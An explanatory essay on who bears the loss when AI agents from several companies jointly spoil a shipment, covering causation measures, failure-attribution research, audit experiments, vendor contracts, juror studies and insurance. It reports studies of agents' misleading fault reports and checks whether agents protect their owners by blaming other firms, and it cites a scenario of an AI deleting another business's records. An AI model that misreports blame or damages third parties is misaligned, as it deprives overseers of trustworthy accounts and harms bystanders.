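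Under this reasoning, a vendor can be liable alongside the employer when its software takes over part of the decision. The company that developed the underlying language model would be harder to hold liable, because no employer delegated hiring to it. The employer remains liable for its own practices whether or not the vendor is also liable.

### Whether causation can divide the loss

Once a court has found several parties at fault, it might hope to use causation to work out how much each contributed. The usual legal test for causation is the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

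In the clinic's case, all three companies fail this test. The distributor would have sent the truck earlier if the order had given a clear arrival date, or if the distributor had asked what "Friday" meant. If the carrier had passed on the temperature forecast, somebody could have moved the medicine to another refrigerator. Each fault was necessary for the loss, and the test gives no reason to hold one company more responsible than another.

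In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure degrees of responsibility. They count the fewest other changes, *k*, that would make the outcome depend on a given party. That party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). For example, if a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one person's vote became decisive at 6 to 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a vote of 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1.

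In the clinic's case, correcting any one of the three faults would have saved the medicine, with no other change needed. So *k* is 0 and each company scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole. A court could divide the $100,000 equally on this basis, but it would then charge the same $33,333 for a vague word as for an ignored forecast.

The result changes when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the loss. Suppose the distributor's agent tells the carrier to keep the medicine at 25 degrees instead of 5, and the carrier's agent switches off the cooling overnight to save fuel. Either mistake alone would have spoiled the medicine, so correcting only one would not have saved it. Under the but-for test, neither company caused the loss, which is absurd, and American courts generally make an exception and treat both faults as causes. On Chockler and Halpern's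 measure, each company scores 1/2, because the other company's fault has to be corrected before the outcome depends on its own.

A company's score depends on what the others did, and it can fall from 1 to 1/2 because somebody else also made a serious mistake. The score also leaves out what each company knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the average of a party's degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

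Suppose the purchasing company thought its wording had a 5% chance of leading to spoiled medicine. Its degree of blame is then 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the carrier's forecast made spoilage 90% likely unless somebody received a warning, the carrier's degree of blame is 0.9. These values are closer to how most people would judge the two companies.

However, a company that never considered the risk would have a degree of blame of zero, which would reward it for not thinking. A court would instead ask what a reasonable company should have expected.

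## Whether an auditor can find where a fault entered

A court can't judge whether a company took reasonable care until somebody establishes what the company's agent did. In the clinic's case, this means reading three companies' records, which could run to thousands of lines. Researchers have tried using language models to do this, an approach they call automated failure attribution. The models now do much better than guessing, but their answers are still too unreliable to be used to decide who pays.

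### Naming the agent and naming the step

An attribution method takes a task and the log of a failed attempt at it, then identifies the agent responsible and the step where that agent went wrong. The log is a list of numbered steps, with one agent acting at each. Some tests also give the method the correct answer to the task, which makes errors easier to spot but is often unavailable in practice.

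*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as finding the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several such errors, the earliest counts as the right answer.

An auditor can name the agent that made a mistake more easily than the step where it happened. Suppose a research agent acted at ten of the fifty steps in a log and made its mistake at step 12. An auditor that answers "research agent, step 30" has the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes agent accuracy as the coarser measure.

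Negligence depends on what the company knew at the time, so a lawsuit may require finding when the agent went wrong as well as which company it belongs to. If the carrier's agent went wrong just after it calculated that the cooling would run out, the carrier had a warning and ignored it, but the carrier may have had no warning if the fault occurred when the agent chose the route.

All three mistakes in the clinic's order were decisive, but counting only the earliest would assign the whole failure to the purchasing company, because its ambiguous date came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it. Under this rule, the failure could fall to the carrier if its agent had the job of protecting the medicine from delays. A court can divide the fault among all three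 companies, but each of these methods assigns it to only one.

### What the best methods achieve

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled those by discussion. Language models then looked for the error in each log by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain it. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step.

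Newer methods do more than read the log:

- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final result and follow handoffs and repeated details backwards. The model then reads mainly the steps that contributed to the result.
- Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how errors spread and pick up to four candidates. A model then judges whether correcting each one would have rescued the task. They call their method EMFA.
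- Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, check whether the agent that received information used it faithfully. In one of their examples, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, and the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy.

The 184 logs consist of 126 short ones, with about 9 steps on average, and 58 longer ones, with about 52.

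| Method and test | Correct answer supplied | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2025, all 184 logs | In half of the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA, all 184 logs | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| EMFA, short logs | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, short logs | No | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| EMFA, longer logs | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| BLADE, longer logs | No | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| CoLFA, 1,140 other logs of about 156 steps | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

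Liao and colleagues report that a random guess would find the right step 19.1% of the time on the short logs and 4.2% on the longer ones, so the methods clearly do better than chance. But agents that track a shipment over a weekend could easily produce hundreds of steps, and on logs of that length the best method named the wrong step three times out of four.

Scores are much higher in tests where researchers planted the errors themselves. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a program that identified the right step in 90.9% of 6,257 such failures, but in 27.1% of 218 failures that arose naturally. The program still found 86.75% of the planted errors when the researchers removed the task and masked the content words. Planted errors therefore seem to change the form of the text in ways a program can recognise without understanding the work.

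Duan and colleagues' program is more useful for making a shortlist. On another set of natural failures, its first choice was right 37.5% of the time, but its top three choices included the error 77.8% of the time. A human expert could check three steps against the source documents much faster than the whole log.

### What the auditor gets to read

Most early tests used logs that recorded what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failures in full, including the agents' instructions, inputs and settings. With complete records, a model correctly identified the agent at fault 66% of the time and the step where the fault entered 30% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, those figures were 54% and 17%. The often-quoted 76% gain is the relative increase from 17% to 30%.

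In the clinic's order, the distributor's output would show a truck booked for Friday, but only its input would show whether the purchasing company had asked for arrival on Friday or had just written "deadline". Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of Zhang and colleagues' 184 failures could not be reliably attributed from the outputs alone.

When the auditor could also rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a correction changed the result, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. An investigator would need working copies of all three companies' agents to do the same for the clinic.

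An auditor needs access to the complete record but does better when it doesn't read everything at once. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the full text of every step in the long logs, its step accuracy fell from 23.6% to 19.3%. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), filtering out irrelevant steps beforehand raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 points.

Even with complete logs, human experts often disagree about where a fault entered. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Yeonjun In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked 289 logs independently and differed over the step at fault in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code. The researchers conclude that the usual tests underrate language models because they accept only one answer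 where several are defensible. That criticism is fair, but such frequent disagreement makes a lawsuit harder, because each of the clinic's suppliers could probably hire a qualified expert who blames another supplier.

### Six companies and one planted defect

In these studies, the auditor read a single log of the whole job. No such log exists for the clinic's order, and an investigator might get only the reports that each company chose to file. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how well an auditor does with only such reports.

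The experiment simulated a supply chain of six links: raw material certification, manufacturing, inspection, freight, intake at a distributor, and intake at a retailer. One agent handled each link, and a separate server for each company limited what its agent could see. Arslan planted one defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document, at one of the first five links. Each agent completed its step and filed a report stating whether it had found a problem, what kind of problem, which step it suspected, and why.

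Arslan had originally set out to test a familiar idea about groups, that people are less likely to raise a problem when they share responsibility for it. Some agents read that they were individually responsible for reporting problems, and others read that they were collectively responsible. Arslan predicted that the difference between the two groups would grow as the number of companies rose from one to three to six.

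In an experiment that sent 345,600 requests to each of two models, agents with individual responsibility were slightly better at telling faulty goods from sound ones, by 3.8 points with one model and 5.9 with the other. This advantage was about the same however many companies took part, and for one model it depended on the most emphatic wording. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that adding companies makes agents keep quiet.

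The auditor, a different language model, had to identify where the defect had entered. It judged each case twice, once from the agents' reports and once from the raw documents. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, the auditor was right 26.0% of the time from the reports and 63.9% from the documents. When they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, it was right 63.2% of the time from the reports and 63.3% from the documents.

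The two models differed in how well their agents guessed the source of a fault. When a document was missing, the GPT agents that reported a problem blamed the first company 95% of the time, wherever the document had gone missing. In 59.5% of the GPT cases, no agent named the true source. In those cases, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the documents. A random choice among the five possible links would have been right 20% of the time. The auditor did worse than chance with the reports because it nearly always picked a company that one of the agents had accused.

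Similarly, if the clinic's distributor reported that it had dispatched the order on time and suggested that the carrier was at fault, an auditor who read only the reports might never check the date on the order.

### Deleting the suspected origin

Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so Arslan ran a narrower test. The auditor read the same reports again with only the line that named the suspected origin removed. Each agent's description of the evidence stayed in.

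| Agents' model | Agents' suggestions | Accuracy with the line | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Included the true source | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Included the true source | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

Deleting the line helped when the agents were wrong and hurt when they were right. Whether it pays overall depends on how often they are wrong. Let *p* be the share of cases in which no agent names the true source. For the GPT agents, deletion gains 41.2 points in those cases and loses 14.7 points in the rest, so the average change is:

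41.2*p* − 14.7(1 − *p*)

This equals zero when *p* = 14.7 ÷ (41.2 + 14.7), or about 0.26, so deletion helps once more than about 26% of suggestions are wrong. If the agents were wrong in 40 of 100 disputes, deletion would lead the auditor to get about 16 more of those 40 right and about 9 fewer of the other 60. If they were wrong in only 10, the auditor would get about 4 more of those right and about 13 fewer of the other 90.

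The Claude agents were wrong in about 27% of cases, close to their break-even point of 25%, and deleting the line left the auditor's overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.5%. The GPT agents were wrong far more often, and deleting the line raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5%. The formula predicts a larger rise, of about 19 points, so it is better at predicting whether deletion helps than how much.

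A company could estimate *p* by planting faults in test orders and counting how often its agents name the right source. The estimate would hold only if real orders resembled the test ones. Arslan also suggests a less drastic change, keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields so that an auditor can work without the conclusions. The auditor could then form a view from the observations before comparing it with the agents' conclusions.

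Even without the misleading line, the auditor scored 45.2% using the GPT agents' reports and 60.3% using the documents. Better reports would narrow the gap, but the auditor would still need the documents.

### False alarms and shielding the owner

Arslan also ran cases with no defect and told the auditor that there might be nothing to find. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT cases and 62.6% of the Claude cases. It blamed no one in any of the 7,996 cases where every agent had stayed silent.

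Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor repeats the agents' suspicions and rarely forms its own. The 7,996 cases are weak evidence for that, because the auditor was right to report nothing in all of them. A more worrying result is that it reported a defect in only about 40% of the cases that had one. An auditor like this could easily miss the failing cooling, which the carrier's agent never mentioned to anyone.

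Arslan found no sign that agents protected their owners, because ownership made no difference after allowing for each agent's position in the chain. With six companies, the GPT agents correctly traced 6.1% of defects that came from their own company and 37.2% of those that came from another. This gap arose because the agent at the faulty link found the defect in its incoming material and so blamed an earlier company. The result is reassuring about agents with neutral instructions, but it doesn't rule out a company instructing its agent to blame others.

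### Replications and limits

Wrong suggestions lowered the scores of every auditor Arslan tried. When the line containing the suggestion was removed, a second inexpensive model gained 38.3 and 25.9 points, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained between 8.5 and 39.0. A stronger model did not always do better without the line. On the GPT agents' reports, GPT-5 reached 28.1% and the original auditor reached 45.2%.

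The loss from deletion when the agents were right varied much more. Arslan repeated the test with a simulated chain of software suppliers, where deletion gained 47.7 and 61.1 points when the agents were wrong and caused no clear loss when they were right, so it would have been worthwhile there even with fairly reliable agents. With the two stronger auditors and the GPT agents, deletion lost 17.5 and 30.0 points when the agents were right, which puts the break-even point above 30%. A company would have to measure its own break-even point rather than rely on the 26%.

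Both supply chains were synthetic, and the agents ran on small models that are now much weaker than the best current ones. One person checked a sample of 40 cases and judged 70% of them unambiguous, against a target of 90%. A follow-up traced this to a badly worded question, but also showed that people could reasonably disagree about whether some missing documents mattered. The deletion test was not part of the original plan, but Arslan did fix the plans for the stronger auditors and the software chain in advance.

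Arslan also planted the defects, so Duan and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust the absolute scores. They cast less doubt on the effect of deleting the line, because the auditor read the same cases with and without it. The larger difference from real disputes is that every faulty case had exactly one defect and nobody had money at stake, whereas the clinic's order had three mistakes and $100,000 at stake.

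### Auditing the work that is still outstanding

Attribution methods choose the faulty step from those in a log, so they are poorly suited to finding an omission, such as a warning that no agent sent. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes recording the work that agents still owe as well as the work they have done.

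The iCORE system has three parts. The first is a graph of what the agents did and produced. The second is a graph of the obligations the task creates, each with an assigned agent and a status such as open, blocked, submitted or accepted. The third links every change in an obligation to the action that caused it and the evidence that supports it. An agent can't mark work as accepted without valid evidence.

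One obligation might be to deliver the medicine at a safe temperature. If the rules also required a temperature reading, the carrier's agent could not have closed that obligation with a delivery note alone. Another rule might require the carrier to warn the customer whenever a forecast shows the cooling running out. The missing warning would then have appeared as an open item under the carrier's name early on Saturday, while somebody could still have moved the medicine.

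In scripted tests with three agents, the score for completing the required work was 0.638 when iCORE only watched and 0.789 when it also sent problems back to an agent for repair. With a very small language model, repair raised the score from 0.356 to 0.667. These tests show that iCORE can catch and correct unfinished work in a controlled setting, but they are weak evidence about agents that work freely, because the model chose from a limited set of responses.

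The method also assumes that the agents cooperate on one task, and that somebody has declared the possible obligations and the acceptable evidence beforehand. Nobody had the authority to do this for the clinic's three suppliers, and iCORE would not have settled what "deadline" meant. When iCORE finds a problem, it does label an agent "responsible", but this means that the agent has the authority to propose a repair, and the researchers expressly separate it from blame.

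### The evidence that companies least want to share

Companies share reports fairly readily because they write them for outsiders. Raw documents and full inputs are more useful to an auditor, but they contain trade secrets and the instructions each company gave its agent. A company that suspects it was at fault has a further reason to offer a report instead.

This is a serious problem for the view that each organisation answers for its own agent. The carrier can investigate its agent with a complete record, but the clinic would receive only the carrier's conclusion, and Arslan's auditor was very bad at recognising wrong conclusions. If the clinic has to prove fault, it also needs a right to see the documents.

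Liability along the whole chain depends less on attribution, because the clinic doesn't have to prove each company's share. Once the clinic has won against one solvent company, attribution errors would mostly shift money among the three companies, which hold the evidence and would have a reason to exchange it. An auditor that names the right agent 70% of the time is a reasonable starting point for negotiating their shares, but a poor basis for a court judgment.

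The findings support the demand for better records but show that signatures on reports are not enough. If the distributor's agent wrongly blames the carrier, a signature may make the accusation more convincing. Records need to preserve what each agent received separately from what it concluded.

A shared framework could require every member to use such a format. Its operator could also plant faults in joint tests, measure how often the agents' suggestions are wrong, and decide whether auditors should see those suggestions. No company could do this alone, because the reports come from every company's agents. But members would have to agree to open their documents after a failure, and they might refuse to join on those terms.

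### Independent investigators

One solution is to show the documents to an investigator but not to the other companies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by the evidence they can access and finds that normally none has all of it. A company that deploys an agent can collect its prompts, logs and tool calls, but usually not the underlying model, which the developer holds. An outsider such as the clinic might have only the dispatch note and the spoiled medicine.

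Some evidence also disappears quickly, because an agent may rewrite its own memory or search a collection of documents that changes daily. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that investigators save a full copy of any memory the agent can change, along with its messages, connected systems and written reasoning. It also recommends that they then describe the incident as a path that led to the harm, including how much freedom the agent had along the way. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that logs may need to be kept after the agent stops running, because harm can appear later.

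*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and deployers set up secure access programmes for investigators. In serious cases, these could include access to the model and the software around it. Companies would have more reason to cooperate if the findings could not be used in lawsuits, but victims would then lose useful evidence.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes with help from the airline and manufacturers, and it can compel them to produce evidence. As a compromise, lawyers suing for damages can't use the Board's report on the probable cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. This is close to Arslan's suggestion of separating observations from conclusions, and a similar rule could suit AI agents.

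No government would send investigators for one spoiled order, so the companies would have to appoint their own. Commodity traders often name an inspection firm in the contract and agree to accept its certificate of quality as final. The clinic's suppliers could name an expert in the same way and grant access to all three sets of records. They would need to do this before the order, because afterwards a company that expected to lose would have little reason to agree.

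### Sealed logs and court orders

The companies could also deposit encrypted logs with a neutral party. Cryptographers can split a key into three shares so that any two open the log. If the distributor, the carrier and an arbitrator each held a share of the key to the carrier's log, the carrier couldn't block an investigation that the other two supported. The distributor couldn't read the log unless the carrier or the arbitrator agreed to help.

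A deposit protects only the evidence that the company chose to record. If the carrier's software never saved the temperature forecast, opening the log wouldn't help. The contract would have to list what goes into the deposit, including the agents' inputs, and somebody would have to check from time to time that the files were complete and readable.

Without such an agreement, the clinic would have to go to court. In an American federal lawsuit, it could demand relevant documents from the companies it sued and subpoena them from others, so it could obtain the carrier's log even if it sued only the purchasing company. A judge can limit who sees trade secrets, for example by restricting them to lawyers and outside experts. European rules on defective products also provide for disclosure, but not for a business like the clinic.

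Court orders come late and are expensive. If lawyers and experts cost $400 an hour, 100 hours of work on a $100,000 claim would cost $40,000. Automated attribution could reduce that cost by suggesting which steps most likely introduced the fault, which an expert could then check against the documents. Guo and colleagues spent about $1.90 analysing all 1,228 of their logs.

The log must also still exist when the court orders its release. An American company must generally preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. If it loses them, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. If the carrier routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, the clinic should write to all three companies in the week the medicine arrives and ask them to keep everything.

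## Whether the party at fault would bear the loss

Even when an investigator finds the fault and a court assigns it, the party that could have prevented the loss may not pay for it. It may have shifted the cost to another company by contract, or it may be insolvent or out of the court's reach.

### What the vendors' contracts leave to the customer

The clinic's carrier probably bought access to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, on standard terms that leave most of the risk of a wrong output with the customer.

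Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers receive outputs "as is", with no promise of accuracy. The customer has to decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. Neither side can recover lost profits or other indirect losses from the other, and neither owes more than the customer paid in the previous twelve months. These limits also cover claims for negligence and strict product liability. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has the same twelve-month cap, except for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

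Some customers face lower caps:

- For services still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less.
- OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* limit its total liability to a merchant to $1,000.
- Consumers can recover up to $100 or twelve months' payments from OpenAI, whichever is more, according to ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' terms. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit is $240.

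Suppose the carrier pays $200 a month for its model, and a court orders it to pay the clinic $60,000. Even if a defect in the model caused the agent to ignore the temperature forecast, the carrier could recover at most $2,400 from the developer, or 4% of what it paid the clinic. It might recover nothing if the loss counted as indirect.

The clinic never agreed to the cap, so it could sue the developer for the full amount. But a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to that application, which means covering the damages and legal fees. The twelve-month cap does not apply to this duty. A court could therefore hold the developer liable, and the carrier could still have to pay. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from its customers, covering claims about the data they supply or about uses that break its rules.

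In return, both developers indemnify business customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither indemnity covers claims that arise from combining the service with another company's technology, as a chain of agents from several companies does.

Users of personal agents accept similar terms. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, users are responsible for supervising their dots and for what the dots do and buy, and they connect other companies' apps at their own risk. According to ConductAtlas, Instacart's customers agree to indemnify the company for access by AI agents they enable.

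Developers still have a commercial reason to fix faults, because dissatisfied customers can switch to another model. But if a carrier can't tell whether the model or its own settings caused a failure, it doesn't know whether switching would help.

### Who can negotiate

Economists would expect two companies to assign each risk to whichever can reduce it more cheaply, and to adjust the price to match. For this to happen, both must know roughly how large the risk is and have some choice about the terms.

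Large customers have some choice. Anthropic accepts amendments that both sides sign, and ConductAtlas advises large businesses to negotiate their liability terms with OpenAI. Other customers generally accept what they are offered. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice. Salesforce's *For Customers* requires anyone buying from the company to accept its main agreement. An August 2025 version of Salesforce's AI policy restricts automated decisions with legal effects and treats any violation of the policy as a material breach of that agreement. Salesforce can change the policy by posting a new version online.

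Similarly, companies that want to reach ChatGPT's users must accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* to connect an app, including through MCP. OpenAI may refuse or remove the app.

A purchasing company that spends millions on AI might persuade a developer to raise the cap. A carrier with two trucks almost certainly couldn't, and it would have little say in its contract with the distributor either. Contracts therefore tend to shift losses to the company with the least bargaining power, whether or not it could have prevented them.

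### How mock jurors divided the fault

If a case reaches an American jury, the jurors may want to blame the agent. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom jurors blame instead when they learn that software can't be legally at fault. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees through the research platform Prolific. Each person judged two of four scenarios, which produced 398 sets of answers.

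Every scenario involved a $100,000 loss, a victim, a person who used an AI system, and the company that developed and deployed it:

- **Fake kidnapping:** A fan makes recordings that imitate an influencer's voice, one of them with AI. A scammer uses one of the recordings to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- **Weight-loss plan:** A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
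- **Leaked manuscript:** An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for other users.
- **Data loss:** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his website, and it deletes the records of an electronics shop that shares his server.

Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system couldn't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

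Among participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 36% blamed the AI system in at least one. They blamed it most often in the manuscript and data-loss scenarios, where the deployer had contributed to the harm.

Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript but reassigned the AI system's 15% differently:

| Answer | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Most the victim could recover |
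|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| One moved it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| One scaled up every share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| One favoured the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

The last column assumes that the law reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, as most American states do.

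Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI system's share goes to anyone except the deployer. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. It leaked only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. A juror who raises every remaining share in proportion meets this definition without having turned against the victim. When the researchers counted only shifts beyond such scaling, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI system changes jurors' view of the others.

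### How jurors responded to joint and several liability

A sympathetic juror who knows that joint and several liability applies might assign a little fault to a wealthy deployer that did nothing wrong, so that it has to cover whatever the user can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with the kidnapping and weight-loss scenarios, which they had designed so that the deployer was blameless.

Participants in this group assigned the deployer no fault in 58 answers before they learned the rule. Afterwards they changed two of the 58, both from 0% to 10%. Compared with participants who learned only proportional rules, the estimated increase in findings of fault was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5. The experiment found no sign that jurors manipulate the rule, but it can't exclude a modest effect.

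The researchers also tested three other rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if it bears at least 51% of the fault. Across all four rules, findings that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 points (interval 0.3 to 7.6). Participants who crossed a threshold never mentioned the money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's share of the fault from 10% to exactly 51% and justified it by assuming that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript was safe, which the scenario didn't mention.

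Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable, with little risk that jurors would abuse the rule. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user with no money, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

Several features of the experiment make that conclusion less certain. The researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably discouraged changes. The researchers did not say whether the user could pay, so participants had less reason to bend the rule, although American courts often keep such information from juries too. Participants also decided alone instead of deliberating as real jurors do.

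The experiment provides little evidence about chains of agents. Every scenario had one AI system and one deployer, which had also developed the system, so nobody had to divide fault among three deployers. The researchers leave any split between a deployer and a separate developer largely to contracts. The data-loss scenario comes closest, because one business's instruction to an agent harmed another business. If the clinic's case reached a jury, jurors would have to assign blame for "the agents" to someone, and these results suggest that they could assign some of it to the clinic. The experiment doesn't show whether the clinic's share would grow or shrink with three deployers in court.

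### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay the clinic even if the carrier had no money, and an insurer that expects to pay for agents' mistakes has a reason to charge careless companies more.

Most business insurance policies predate AI agents and neither mention nor exclude AI, but the industry has begun to write exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

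An insurance exclusion can reverse what each side wants to prove. If the carrier's policy excluded generative AI, its insurer would argue that the agent caused the loss by ignoring the forecast, while the carrier would have a reason to blame the late dispatch or the refrigeration unit. The clinic might need the agent's log to prove that the carrier was careless, but the insurer could use the same log to show that the carrier had no cover.

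Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the initial assessment. For example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting claims. It would be less useful for the agents that misunderstood "deadline", because they would have performed exactly as they did in testing.

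Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a certificate. Its standard for agents, AIUC-1, covers security, reliability and accountability, among other areas. An outside auditor reviews the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave at least once a quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance based on this certificate in early 2026. One advantage over certificates whose issuers only collect a fee is that the insurers behind such a policy lose money if the standard is too lax. However, the certificate covers one company's agent, so it would not have revealed the confusion over the date.

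The clinic could also insure the medicine. Cargo insurance pays the owner of damaged goods whichever company was at fault. But the Institute Cargo Clauses, the standard terms of the London market, exclude losses caused by delay, even if an insured event caused the delay. The medicine spoiled because the journey outlasted the cooling, so an insurer would have good grounds to refuse the claim. The clinic would need a policy that expressly covers delay and changes in temperature.

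### Evidence and correlated losses

A liability insurer generally pays only if its customer is legally liable, so it needs much the same evidence as the clinic. Once it has paid, it can usually take over its customer's claims against the other companies, and then it needs their logs too. It also needs records of past losses to set a premium, but few exist for agents that work across companies. Unlike the clinic, the insurer can make good records a condition of cover before anything goes wrong.

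Correlated losses are harder for an insurer to manage than independent ones. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects to pay 1,000 × 1% × $100,000 = $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $2 million in only one or two years out of a thousand. A premium of $1,500 per customer would bring in $1.5 million, and a modest reserve would cover the years when claims exceed that.

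Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects every one of them. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. It would need 67 years of premiums to cover that payout.

Real customers fall between these extremes, and using different models helps only partly, since models often make the same mistakes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company that used agents, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once.

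This can happen with ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%.

An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any one event, or by limiting how many customers it accepts that use the same model. With a per-event limit, the more people an event harms, the less cover there is for each of them. To apply either limit, the insurer has to know which model each customer's agent uses. In a long chain of agents, the customer may not know which models the other companies' agents use.

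### When the company at fault can't pay

Insolvency affects how careful companies are as well as whether victims get paid. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company has $50,000 in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, a risk that a $2,000 precaution would remove. The expected loss is $10,000, so the precaution is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its $50,000, so its own expected loss is only $500, and it saves money by doing nothing. Stricter liability wouldn't change its decision, because it could already lose everything.

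Joint and several liability moves the unpaid share to the solvent companies, but a victim who is partly at fault may have to bear some of it. In one California case cited by Nguyen and colleagues, a driver was 20% at fault for his own injuries and one defendant was 10% at fault. The court divided an insolvent defendant's share between them in proportion to their fault, so the driver bore two thirds of it.

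Some new AI laws divide liability according to each party's share of the fault. Colorado will do this for developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases from January 2027, as Nguyen and colleagues note. If a small deployer becomes insolvent, a rejected applicant may be unable to recover the deployer's share from the developer, even if the developer is wealthy.

Insurance helps if the insolvent company had it. In the UK, a 2010 statute lets a victim claim directly from an insolvent company's liability insurer, so the money doesn't go to the company's other creditors. The insurer can still rely on most of the policy's exclusions.

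### When the claim is too small to bring

A shop that loses $40 on an order from a stranger's agent has little reason to sue. In California, filing a small claim costs $30. The shop would normally get the fee back if it won, but it would first have to find out whose agent placed the order, and a morning in court could easily cost the owner more than $40. If the same fault cost 100,000 shops $40 each, they would lose $4 million in total, and quite possibly none of them would sue.

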